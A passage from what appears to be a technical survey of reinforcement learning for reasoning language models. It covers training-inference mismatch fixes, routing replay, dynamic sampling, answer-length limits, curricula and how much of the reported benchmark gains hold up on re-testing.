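$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t .$$

With $\delta_t=0.001$, the approximation is good over 100 tokens, where the product is 1.105 and the sum gives 1.1, but it fails over 10,000 tokens, where the product is about 22,000 and the sum gives 11. Token-level training therefore depends on keeping both the mismatch and the staleness small.

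Numerical mismatch is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a router scores the experts and activates the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the token then passes through different parameters. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in one program and ran the same text through another. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

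The mismatch also grows during training. After 60 steps in one of their collapsed runs, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, saw the same growth before every collapse and suggest using it as an early warning. They suspect that training itself drives the growth, but have not shown how.

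### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's gradient by the missing factor, with a cap:

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}},\;C\right).$$

If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the inference program gave it 0.2, the weight is 1.5. If the inference program gave it 0.1, the ratio is 3, and a cap of $C=2$ reduces the weight to 2. CISPO makes the same trade-off, but applies a similar cap to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities.

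Within weeks, several open-source training libraries had adopted the method. One of them, verl, now keeps three probabilities for each token: one from the program that generated the answer, one from the training program before the update, and one from the training program's current state. It uses the first to correct for the source of the data and the second as the reference point for clipping.

Truncated importance sampling also lets developers accept a larger mismatch in exchange for faster generation. Storing numbers in 8 bits makes generation faster but less exact, and *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop version of the post, reports that the correction still keeps training stable. However, a fixed cap corrects every batch with the same strength, regardless of how large its mismatch is. *AIS* (2026) therefore adjusts the strength from batch to batch.

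A stricter method computes one ratio for the whole answer and drops the answer if the ratio exceeds a limit. This avoids the token-level approximation, but whole-answer ratios vary so widely that learning is slow.

Qi and colleagues raise two objections to all such corrections. First, if a system does not otherwise need the training program's old probabilities, computing them takes an extra pass that accounts for about a quarter of the training computation. Second, the corrections tune the parameters for the training program, but users get answers from the inference program, so a model can lose some accuracy in deployment.

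### Changing the number format

Another approach is to make the two programs agree more closely. MiniMax-M1's developers had already raised the output layer to 32-bit precision. This layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every candidate next token, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding a score of about 20 can therefore shift it by up to 0.06, which changes the token's odds by about 6%. Qi and colleagues cite reports that the 32-bit output layer alone did not prevent collapse, though ScaleRL, a large study of training compute, later measured a clear benefit.

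Qi and colleagues instead switched both programs from BF16 to the older FP16 format throughout. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of possible values, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 uses 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 is eight times as precise. Its range is narrower, however. Its largest value is only about 65,000, and very small gradients can round to zero, though training libraries have long handled this by scaling gradients up and then back down. Developers prefer BF16 for pretraining because it avoids these problems. By the time reinforcement learning starts, a model's values have settled into a known range, so precision matters more than range.

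To compare algorithms, they built a training set on which a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100%. They sampled 40 answers to each MATH problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved 20% to 80% of the time. They then trained with four updates per batch in two software libraries. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in the other before its accuracy fell. Truncated importance sampling raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs collapsed too. Runs that dropped whole answers with large ratios stayed stable and reached 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with an uncapped ratio for the whole answer beat every BF16 method. FP16 training reached 99% and scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the best stable BF16 method.

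FP16 also helped in runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model derived from Llama. Training in BF16 became stable when the inference program used 32-bit precision, but generation then took nearly three times as long. Qi and colleagues concluded that low precision was the root cause of the mismatch.

Ke and colleagues' results suggest a narrower cause. They trained in BF16 and ran the training and inference programs in every combination of compiled and uncompiled modes. A compiled program merges several operations and rounds only the final result, while an uncompiled one rounds after each operation. Training was stable when the two programs used the same mode and collapsed when they used different ones. Switching the inference program to uncompiled mode fixed the problem without raising the training precision.

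They then changed just one part of the network in the training program, the step that encodes each token's position, so that it rounded in the same places as the inference program. All four of their Qwen-family models had collapsed with the default settings, but none did after this change. The learning rule stayed the same, and training computation took at most about 2% longer. The change reduced the average KL divergence between the two programs by only 3% to 22% in the three models they measured. Adding precision to a different part of the network increased the divergence in two of the three.

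Ke and colleagues suggest that where the programs disagree may matter more than how much they disagree on average. Their evidence covers one model family and two sets of mathematics problems. This explanation is compatible with the FP16 results, because FP16 shrinks rounding errors everywhere, including in the places that destabilize training.

### Replaying the choice of experts

For mixture-of-experts models, developers can remove the largest source of mismatch directly. Ma and colleagues record which experts the inference program used for each token and make the training program use the same ones. If $I_i$ is 1 for a recorded expert and 0 for the others, expert $i$ gets the weight

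$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is the router's score in the training program. The selection comes from the inference program, but the training program still calculates how much each selected expert contributes, so the router can keep learning. This halved the KL divergence on Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.00075, close to the value for the model without experts, and slowed training by 3.45%.

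The Qwen team's earlier form of replay, which GRPO needed but GSPO did not, reuses the experts that the old policy selected in the training program. It therefore does not correct the mismatch between the training and sampling programs, and it has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

Ma and colleagues tested their version with one update per batch, on a base model and a copy of it that they had first trained to follow instructions. The table gives the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks. If a run collapsed within 180 steps, the step at which it did so is in brackets.

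| Method | Instruction-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 (60) | 61.7 (105) |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 66.2 (105) | 69.2 |
| GRPO with routing replay | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GRPO with both | 70.1 | 69.2 |

Adding truncated importance sampling to replay did not help, presumably because little mismatch remained to correct. Each figure is the highest of many evaluations in a single run, so gaps of one or two points may be noise. The difference in stability is more convincing, and it also appeared on multi-turn programming tasks. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps on these tasks and reached 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, while training with replay remained stable and reached 38.6%.

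Other developers have reached similar conclusions. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for stability that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. Zheng and colleagues compared methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With one update per batch, the most stable method was a basic policy gradient that corrected for the inference program's probabilities. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and replay.

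Replay makes the gradient less accurate because it optimizes the policy as if the current router had selected the recorded experts, although it might select others. *PR2* (2026) argues that the recorded choices become outdated as the router learns, and tries to predict how the router will change.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's safeguards

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines replay with several other changes to GRPO. DeepSeek had used replay since its V3-0324 model, before Ma and colleagues published their replay method.

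One of the other changes drops badly mismatched wrong answers. An answer leaves the update if its advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)}>\delta .$$

The numerator comes from the inference program and the denominator from the current policy, so the test accounts for both numerical mismatch and staleness. It excludes wrong answers that the current policy has become much less likely to write, but keeps right answers regardless of their ratio. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

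Another mismatch arises because developers often exclude very unlikely tokens during sampling, for example by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.50 is then sampled with probability 0.50/0.95, or about 0.526. If the training program still uses 0.50, the importance ratio is 0.95 even though the policy has not changed. DeepSeek removes this discrepancy by storing the list of allowed tokens and applying it during training.

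DeepSeek also corrected the KL penalty. With GRPO's estimate $D$, the penalty pulls on a token's log-probability with a force of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1$. If the reference model gives a token 100 times the policy's probability, the force is 99, and one rare token can dominate the update. Multiplying $D$ by the importance ratio $\rho$ before taking the gradient changes the force to

$$\rho\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta},$$

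which is 4.6 in the same case when $\rho=1$.

DeepSeek reports that these changes made training more stable, but it reports no tests that remove one change at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. It says dropping mismatched answers helped in "certain training scenarios".

### Updating the policy while it writes

Samples become stale mostly because developers try to keep processors busy. Answers vary greatly in length, and in a conventional system, processors that finish early sit idle until the longest answers are done and training can start. Developers can reduce this idle time by generating more answers at once and splitting them across several updates, but by the last update, the answers come from an older version of the model.

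*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) runs generation and training at the same time on separate processors. After each update, the inference program pauses briefly, loads the new parameters and continues the answers it was writing. The beginning of a long answer may therefore come from a policy many updates old and the end from a recent one. The program keeps the stored calculations for earlier tokens, although the old parameters produced them. Recomputing them made little difference to the probabilities.

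They measured how far the data had drifted by the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the importance ratios. It is 1 if all the ratios are equal. If half are 0.5 and half are 1.5, it is 0.8, meaning that the batch is worth about 80% as many fresh samples.

The experiment trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model for 1,000 updates on 128 H100 processors, 48 for generation and 80 for training. PipelineRL reached the same reward in about half the time of a conventional system that made 32 updates per round of generation. Conventional training diverged with 64 updates per round. PipelineRL's oldest tokens were more outdated than in any conventional run, but its effective sample size was similar to that of conventional training with 8 updates per round, and it learned as much per sample, so the gain was in speed. The factor of two is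 approximate because the researchers simulated the conventional system by modifying their own and estimated its throughput.

Running the two stages at once does not remove the numerical mismatch. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns that staleness and numerical mismatch can make each other worse, because importance weights for stale data can amplify numerical errors.

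### Repairs and algorithms

Matching the programs' rounding, switching to FP16 and replaying experts are engineering repairs that bring training closer to the assumptions behind the equations. Truncated importance sampling and DeepSeek's rule for dropping answers change the learning rule, partly to compensate for the same numerical mismatch. Developers accept staleness, however, in exchange for speed. Repairs to the arithmetic can't remove it, so the algorithm needs a rule for how much outdated data to tolerate.

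Some earlier algorithmic gains seem to have come from compensating for mismatch. The best evidence concerns GSPO, which averages token ratios over the whole answer. With eight updates per batch, Ma and colleagues measured a best average score of 48.8 for GRPO, whose training collapsed, and 66.8 for GSPO. With routing replay, the scores were 68.1 and 69.0, so GSPO's lead shrank from 18 points to about one. Replay also keeps the experts fixed between updates, so staleness probably accounts for part of the original lead.

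Qi and colleagues found that differences between algorithms nearly vanished in FP16. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose training problems that a good algorithm could solve almost all of, and methods that all approach 100% are hard to tell apart. But the algorithms' scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 were also close. The comparison tested only corrections to the importance ratio, not other refinements such as the rule for averaging losses.

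Numerical mismatch may also explain some collapses that researchers have attributed to other causes. In Zhang and colleagues' run with one update per batch, any mismatch between the programs would have gone uncorrected. Repeating that run with matched rounding would show whether GRPO itself caused the collapse.

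## Choosing problems and controlling answer length

Even when the generation and training programs agree perfectly, the policy learns nothing from part of each batch. GRPO computes advantages from differences in reward within a group, so if all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Several refinements change which problems and answers enter the update. *DAPO* lists the gain from each step of its recipe, and these refinements account for 17 of the 20 points between plain GRPO and the full recipe.

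### Groups without a signal

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers has no mix of right and wrong answers with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

The table shows how often this happens and the average number of answers the policy must generate to get one useful group (one with both right and wrong answers). Success rates of 10% and 90% give the same figures, as do 1% and 99%.

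| Success rate | No signal, groups of 8 | Answers per useful group | No signal, groups of 16 | Answers per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 | under 0.01% | 16 |
| 90% | 43% | 14 | 19% | 20 |
| 99% | 92% | 104 | 85% | 108 |

The waste grows during training as more problems become easy. Groups without a signal still count in the batch average, which shrinks the update, and they leave fewer problems to average out the noise. If the objective includes a KL penalty, these groups also still pull the policy towards the reference model.

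The simplest fix is to drop these groups. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this makes GRPO more stable when the data come from the current policy. In a batch of 128 problems with a 90% success rate, about 73 groups remain, and averaging over 73 instead of 128 raises the weight of each by 75%. AdamW would cancel this factor if it were constant, but it varies with the share of useful groups in each batch.

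*POLARIS*, a 2025 recipe for small reasoning models, fills the gaps with copies of randomly chosen useful groups. An, Xie and colleagues, who developed it, claim this gives the benefits of DAPO's method without generating extra answers. But the copies add no new information, so they can restore the size of the update but can't make it less noisy.

### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups of answers that provide no training signal and samples other problems until the batch is full. Each batch then holds 512 problems with 16 answers each, and every problem has both correct and incorrect answers. Dynamic sampling was the last technique added to the recipe, and it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the additions.

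Refilling the batch does not change where the average update points. Write $g$ for one group's contribution to the gradient, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. Since $g$ is zero for groups without a signal,

$$\mathbb E[g\mid\text{mixed results}]=\frac{\mathbb E[g]}{\Pr(\text{mixed results})}.$$

Dynamic sampling makes the update larger and less noisy, though an unfiltered batch with more problems would also reduce the noise. Unlike that larger batch, dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups steady as problems become easy, but it requires more sampling per update.

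Comparisons by training step leave out this extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the steps reported with dynamic sampling count only updates, and that there can be five times as many rounds of sampling. DAPO beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on the same base model in half as many steps, but these were also updates, so DAPO did not necessarily generate half as many answers.

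DAPO reports that training still reached the same score in less time. Conventional systems can generate the extra answers on processors that would otherwise be idle, but a system like PipelineRL has little idle time.

In *AdaC-GRPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared DAPO and GRPO using the same number of rollouts to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to solve Sudoku puzzles from images. DAPO solved 54.0% of the test puzzles and GRPO 42.7%. Three GRPO runs differed by less than 2 points, so the gap is probably real, although they ran DAPO only once and its other changes to GRPO may have contributed. Dynamic sampling can apparently improve results without a larger sampling budget, at least when many problems are far too easy or too hard.

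### Getting useful groups for less

Dynamic sampling identifies a useless group only after the model has generated its answers. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead trains an estimator that predicts each problem's success rate, and samples answers only for problems of intermediate difficulty. An earlier method, GRESO, skips problems whose answers all received the same reward in previous passes through the data.

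*Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group of attempts partway through if they look likely to end with the same reward. It trains agents that take 20 to 30 steps per attempt, and generating these attempts takes about 95% of the training time. Over 60 rounds of training, stopping early saved time without lowering test scores.

The number of answers can also depend on the problem. The method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once it has a correct answer. If every answer is wrong, it replaces one with a correct answer from earlier in training. Polaris does the same when all eight answers in a group are wrong. The replacement restores a training signal, but an outdated one, because it comes from an older policy.

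More varied answers also make mixed results more likely. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) describes a sampler that spreads a group's answers more evenly over the possibilities than independent draws do. Training with it produced fewer groups without a signal and reached the same pass@1 in half as many steps. Since the sampler draws the same number of answers per step, training should also need only half as many answers.

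Polaris gets more varied answers by raising the sampling temperature $T$. Each token's score is divided by $T$ before the scores are turned into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If one token is nine times as likely as another at $T=1$, it is 4.8 times as likely at $T=1.4$. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was stable up to a temperature of about 1.4, dropped slightly between there and 1.55, and collapsed at higher temperatures. An and colleagues started training at 1.4 and raised the temperature to 1.45 and then 1.5 as the policy's answers became more alike. In their comparison, this worked better than a constant temperature.

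### Dropping problems that are too easy

Developers can also remove unsuitable problems before training. An and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model, which first attempted each of 40,000 mathematics problems eight times. One training run used all the problems, another used the 26,000 that the model had not solved all eight times, and a third used the 19,000 that it had solved at most four times.

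Removing only the perfectly solved problems gave the best results. The strict filter removed another 7,000 problems that the model had solved five to seven times out of eight. Those problems had just produced useful groups, while many of the problems it kept had no right answers. Polaris therefore uses the mild filter and applies it again after each stage of training, removing problems with a recent accuracy above 90%. With eight answers per problem, only a perfect score exceeds 90%. A problem that the policy solves 90% of the time gets a perfect score 43% of the time, so the filter also discards some problems that the policy has not quite mastered.

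Wolfe's overview, *GRPO++*, reports that Olmo 3 leaves out the easiest and hardest problems. It also quotes Lambert's advice that each large batch should contain trivial, moderately hard and nearly impossible questions. Under GRPO, most of the trivial and nearly impossible questions would produce no learning signal until the policy changes.

Training on easy problems may harm the model as well as waste answers. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on about 4,000 problems that it solved at least seven times out of eight. Its pass@k at large $k$ fell below its starting level. Training on about 4,000 problems that it solved at most once in eight attempts raised pass@k, but progress was much slower. Filtering out easy problems can therefore affect what the policy learns as well as how fast it learns.

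### Answers that reach the length limit

Every training run sets a maximum answer length. An answer cut off at this limit has no final result to check, so it is usually scored as wrong. Training then makes every token of that answer less likely, even if the reasoning was sound and needed another 500 tokens to finish.

DAPO's first change to plain GRPO was to exclude cut-off answers from the loss, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. The developers call this overlong filtering and report that it also made training much more stable. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the documentation of a family of programming models, the filter allowed a model trained on answers of up to 32,000 tokens to make use of 64,000.

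The filter has two side effects. A wrong answer that finishes within the length limit gets a negative advantage, but one that reaches the limit gets none, so training no longer discourages endless repetition. The filter can also leave a group's advantages with a sum other than zero. Suppose a group has two right answers, three wrong ones and three cut-off ones, and the program still counts the cut-off answers as wrong when it computes the average. Without division by the spread, the right answers contribute +1.5 in total and the remaining wrong ones only −0.75.

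DAPO then added a graded penalty near the limit. For an answer of $|o|$ tokens, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & |o|\le 16{,}384,\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<|o|\le 20{,}480,\\[6pt] -1 & |o|>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

The program adds the length penalty to a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. The penalty encourages shorter answers, but even the longest right answer scores higher than any wrong one. Adding it raised the benchmark score from 38% to 41%.

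GRPO can give a small penalty a large effect because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. If seven right answers score 1 and an eighth, slightly too long, scores 0.99, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven right ones. DAPO's dynamic sampling prevents this by discarding groups based on correctness alone, but the developers added it only after measuring the penalty's gain. Some of the three points may therefore have come from groups whose scores differed only because of length.

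A program can also end an answer by inserting text that prompts the policy for its final result. The checker can then score that result, and the reward reflects how far the reasoning had got. On true-or-false questions, however, this would also reward lucky guesses.

*Step-GRPO* (2026) makes the policy end its response well before the length limit when it already seems confident of its answer. Checking the policy's confidence slowed generation, but shorter answers sped up the other stages of training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, each training step took about 2% longer than under GRPO during the first 50 steps and 11% less time during the next 50. Unlike DAPO's reward, the reward in Step-GRPO is meant to teach the policy to leave out reasoning it no longer needs.

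### Making room for longer answers

Processors can sit idle while waiting for the longest answers in a batch to finish. This wastes a lot of time at a limit of 128,000 tokens, where 80% of the answers might end within 64,000. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method from Tencent, pauses unfinished answers after a set number of tokens and continues them in the next round, while the finished ones go into the update. With a 64,000-token limit and four segments, a step took 601 seconds instead of 1,240.

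The segments of one answer come from successive versions of the policy. Du and colleagues set every importance ratio to 1, as if the current policy had written the whole answer. This worked better than using the correct ratio for each segment. Training with a limit of 128,000 tokens raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 70.9% to 85.1%. The recipe included other changes, such as leaving out tokens that the policy already predicted with near certainty.

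An approach that takes less compute is to start with a low length limit and raise it in stages. Luo, Tan and colleagues used it for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had first learned from R1's answers. Agentica's model documentation, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, gives a limit of about 8,000 tokens for the first 1,040 steps, 16,000 until step 1,520 and 24,000 after that. The AIME 2024 score rose from 22.9% to 33% in the first stage, then to 38% and 43% in the next two. The same model scored 28.8% in the standard evaluation before this training, so the 22.9% probably reflects answers that the first limit cut off, and part of the first stage's gain probably came from learning to finish within that limit.

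The whole run took 3,800 hours on A100 processors. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek's experiment with a model of this size would take at least 70,000 hours. But that estimate assumes about 8,000 steps with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, while DeepScaleR reached its score in roughly 1,700, so raising the limit in stages can account for only part of the 18-fold reduction.

The method transfers poorly to stronger models. An and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's recipe barely improved Qwen3 models and sometimes made them worse. They warn against a low length limit in the first stage and recommend starting with the full length if the budget allows. A low limit acts as a harsh length penalty, which could most harm a model that already uses long answers well. They trained their own 4-billion-parameter model for 700 steps with limits of about 40,000, 48,000 and 52,000 tokens,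 which took ten days on 32 H800 processors. It scored 81.2% on AIME 2024, but they tested it with longer answers than the original Qwen3 model, so training does not explain the whole score.

### Problems that the policy almost never solves

Sampling more answers is a poor way to learn from very hard problems. If the policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers contains a correct one. A curriculum is meant to raise the success rate first, by training on easier problems that require the same skills.

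*AdaC-GRPO* sorts Sudoku puzzles into 12 levels by grid size and the number of deductions they require. Between stages, the policy attempts a sample of puzzles from each level, and training then moves to the level with the highest success rate between 30% and 80%. This testing adds about 8% to training time. The method solved 21.9% of the largest puzzles, which have 9×9 grids, compared with 8.6% for DAPO and 3.9% for GRPO. DAPO did slightly better on the smallest puzzles.

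The curriculum helped because the policy was better prepared when it reached the large puzzles. There, 99.7% of DAPO's groups had no signal, compared with 54.7% of the curriculum's, so DAPO needed 333 groups to find a useful one and the curriculum needed about two. The curriculum also needed its intermediate levels. When Li, Liu and colleagues sorted the puzzles by grid size alone, accuracy on the 9×9 grids fell to 1.2%. AdaRFT, an older curriculum that favours the problems with the highest error rate, reached 4.3%.

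The benefit was much smaller on a set of Chinese mathematics problems with images, where the curriculum scored 48.7% and GRPO 47.7%. The model could solve 46.9% of them before this training, so few groups would have lacked a training signal. Devvrit and colleagues likewise report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that a curriculum mainly affects how quickly training approaches its final level.

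QuestA makes a hard problem easier by adding the beginning of a solution to the question. Suppose a solution has two parts and the policy gets each right 1% of the time. It finds the whole solution once in 10,000 attempts, but with the first part given, it succeeds once in 100. The hints contained half of the written solution for 100 training steps, then a quarter for another 1,900. A final stage without hints brought no further gain.

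In tests without hints, the model's pass@1 rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Training with half-solution hints throughout reached an average of 60.3%. These gains are measured against the model before this round of reinforcement learning, so they include any improvement that training without hints would have produced. In a direct comparison on hard problems, runs with hints learned faster than runs without them and stayed more accurate throughout.

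The number of problems that the model failed in all 32 attempts fell from five to two on AIME 2024 and from six to three on AIME 2025. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an even chance of failing all 32 attempts. Training on hard problems without hints also raised pass@k, but more slowly.

When the policy sometimes solves a problem, saving compute and making the problem learnable differ only in degree. Dynamic sampling, filtering and staged limits mostly save compute on problems that already give some signal. The Sudoku curriculum went further. The model trained with it solved 7.4% of the puzzles at the second-hardest level, where models trained with GRPO and DAPO solved none. Hints can also help with problems that the policy would never solve alone, but QuestA took its hints from solutions written by R1, a much larger model,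 so some of its gain may come from R1's knowledge.

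## How much of a reported gain is real

QuestA's gain of 10.7 points on AIME 2024 amounts to about three problems. Most of the gains in the preceding sections are smaller, and most come from a single training run per method. Gains this small can be due to chance or to a weak comparison method, and some may depend on Qwen models, which dominate this research.

### Noise from answers, problems and training runs

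Suppose a developer draws $N$ problems at random from all problems of the same kind and samples $n$ answers to each. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a problem, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac1N\left[\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb E[p(1-p)]}{n}\right].$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from the random sampling of tokens. On AIME, a policy might solve ten of the 30 problems 90% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 10%. With one answer per problem, token sampling gives a standard error of 6.9 points and the choice of problems gives 6.0, for a total of 9.1. Sampling 32 answers per problem cuts the error from token sampling to 1.2 points, but the error from the choice of problems stays at 6.0, so the total is still 6.1. Only a larger test can reduce it much further.

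Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, because both face the same mix of easy and hard ones. The remaining error depends on how unevenly the gain is spread across problems. If a refinement raises the success rate by 30 points on ten problems and changes nothing on the other twenty, the average gain is 10 points with a standard error of 2.6, even with unlimited answers per problem. That error would be zero if the refinement produced the same gain on every problem.

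Training also adds noise, because two runs of the same recipe with different seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) produce different models. Sampling more answers or testing on more problems measures each model more precisely, but a developer has to repeat the training to learn how much the results vary between runs.

### Re-testing published models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine published models with 20 seeds each on identical hardware and software. They did not retrain the models, so the seeds changed only the sampled answers. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the small competition tests. Independent answers to 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably the gap between the highest and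 lowest scores across seeds.

Evaluation settings had effects of a similar size. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Repeating the same evaluation on five computer clusters moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Given how much that model's score varies between runs, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

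They then re-tested published models under one procedure, with ten runs on each AIME test and sampling settings tuned for each model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a similar check in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using 32 answers per problem and a shared answer checker. The table compares the published AIME 2024 scores with the results of both re-tests.

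| Model | Published | 32-answer re-test | Ten-run re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, 1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| Dr. GRPO, 7B | 43.3 | – | 28.0 |
| STILL-3, 1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| Polaris, 7B | 72.6 | 66.5 | – |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 | – |
| DAPO, 32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | – |

The two re-tests agree to within about 3 points on the models they share. Nearly all the published scores are higher, as one would expect if developers tend to publish the best of several evaluations. The published scores also come from different prompts, temperatures and numbers of answers, so Tu and colleagues treat the gaps as evidence of how sensitive scores are to the evaluation. On other benchmarks, the re-tested score was sometimes higher than the published one. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, the ProRL model scored 6.4 points more than its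 developers had reported.

Dr. GRPO's score of 43.3% was 13 right answers out of 30, with one answer per problem at temperature zero. Always choosing the most probable token makes the score repeatable, but each answer may still be right or wrong by luck. DAPO's score, an average over 32 answers per problem, held up.

A lower score does not necessarily mean a smaller gain, because the starting model's score may also have been too high. The next table therefore gives gains over the same starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. The gains and standard errors are calculated from the means and standard deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues published.

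| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 ± 2.1 | +2.4 ± 2.6 | −0.7 ± 0.7 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 ± 2.4 | +1.7 ± 2.1 | +1.7 ± 0.4 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.6 | +1.7 ± 1.1 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.0 | +3.0 ± 0.7 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 2.6 | +8.0 ± 2.1 | +2.9 ± 0.6 |

They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. This slightly understates FastCuRL's improvement, since its gains exceed two standard errors on all three tests. Their summary chart compares average scores with the spread of single runs, which is about three times the standard error of a ten-run average. DeepScaleR's published score was 14 points above the starting model's, but the gain was only 8 points in the re-test.

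All of these are gains from reinforcement learning as a whole. A single refinement usually adds much less over plain GRPO. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, ten runs on one AIME test would not be enough to reliably detect a 2-point gain from a refinement.

### Weak comparison methods

Developers usually tune a new method but run GRPO with standard settings. This difference can matter a lot. In DeepSeek's early test of PPO, correcting $\lambda$ closed most of the gap to GRPO. A more recent case is C3PO, from *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026). It adds random noise to the network's parameters during generation, so that the 16 answers to a problem come from four slightly different policies. This is meant to reduce the number of groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

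On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the new method was tested at three noise levels. Its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 41.4% at the lowest level and 44.0% at the middle one, and training collapsed at the highest. GRPO scored 43.0% with its learning rate fixed at $10^{-6}$. The new method beat GRPO at only one of the three settings, and a little tuning of GRPO might have closed that one-point gap.

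Scores copied from other papers make an even weaker comparison. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, propose a method called ISPO, which adds signals from the policy's own probabilities to the reward. One of them measures how much the reasoning $T$ raises the probability of the final answer $A$ to a question $Q$:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\Big[\log p_\theta(A\mid Q,T)-\log p_\theta(A\mid Q)\Big].$$

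This value counts in favour of correct answers and against wrong ones. It varies within a group even when the answers are all correct or all wrong, so such groups still produce an update.

ISPO scored 48.9% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 30.0% for GRPO, a far larger gap than most in this literature. But Chen and colleagues took the comparison scores from earlier papers, whose training and evaluation may have differed from theirs. Their table also lists Dr. GRPO at 30.0% for this model, although its developers had published 43.3%. ISPO's lead over that published score is 5.6 points, or less than two problems. Two other methods in the table also scored 43.3%. On MATH-500, which has far more problems, ISPO leads Dr. GRPO by 1.8 points.

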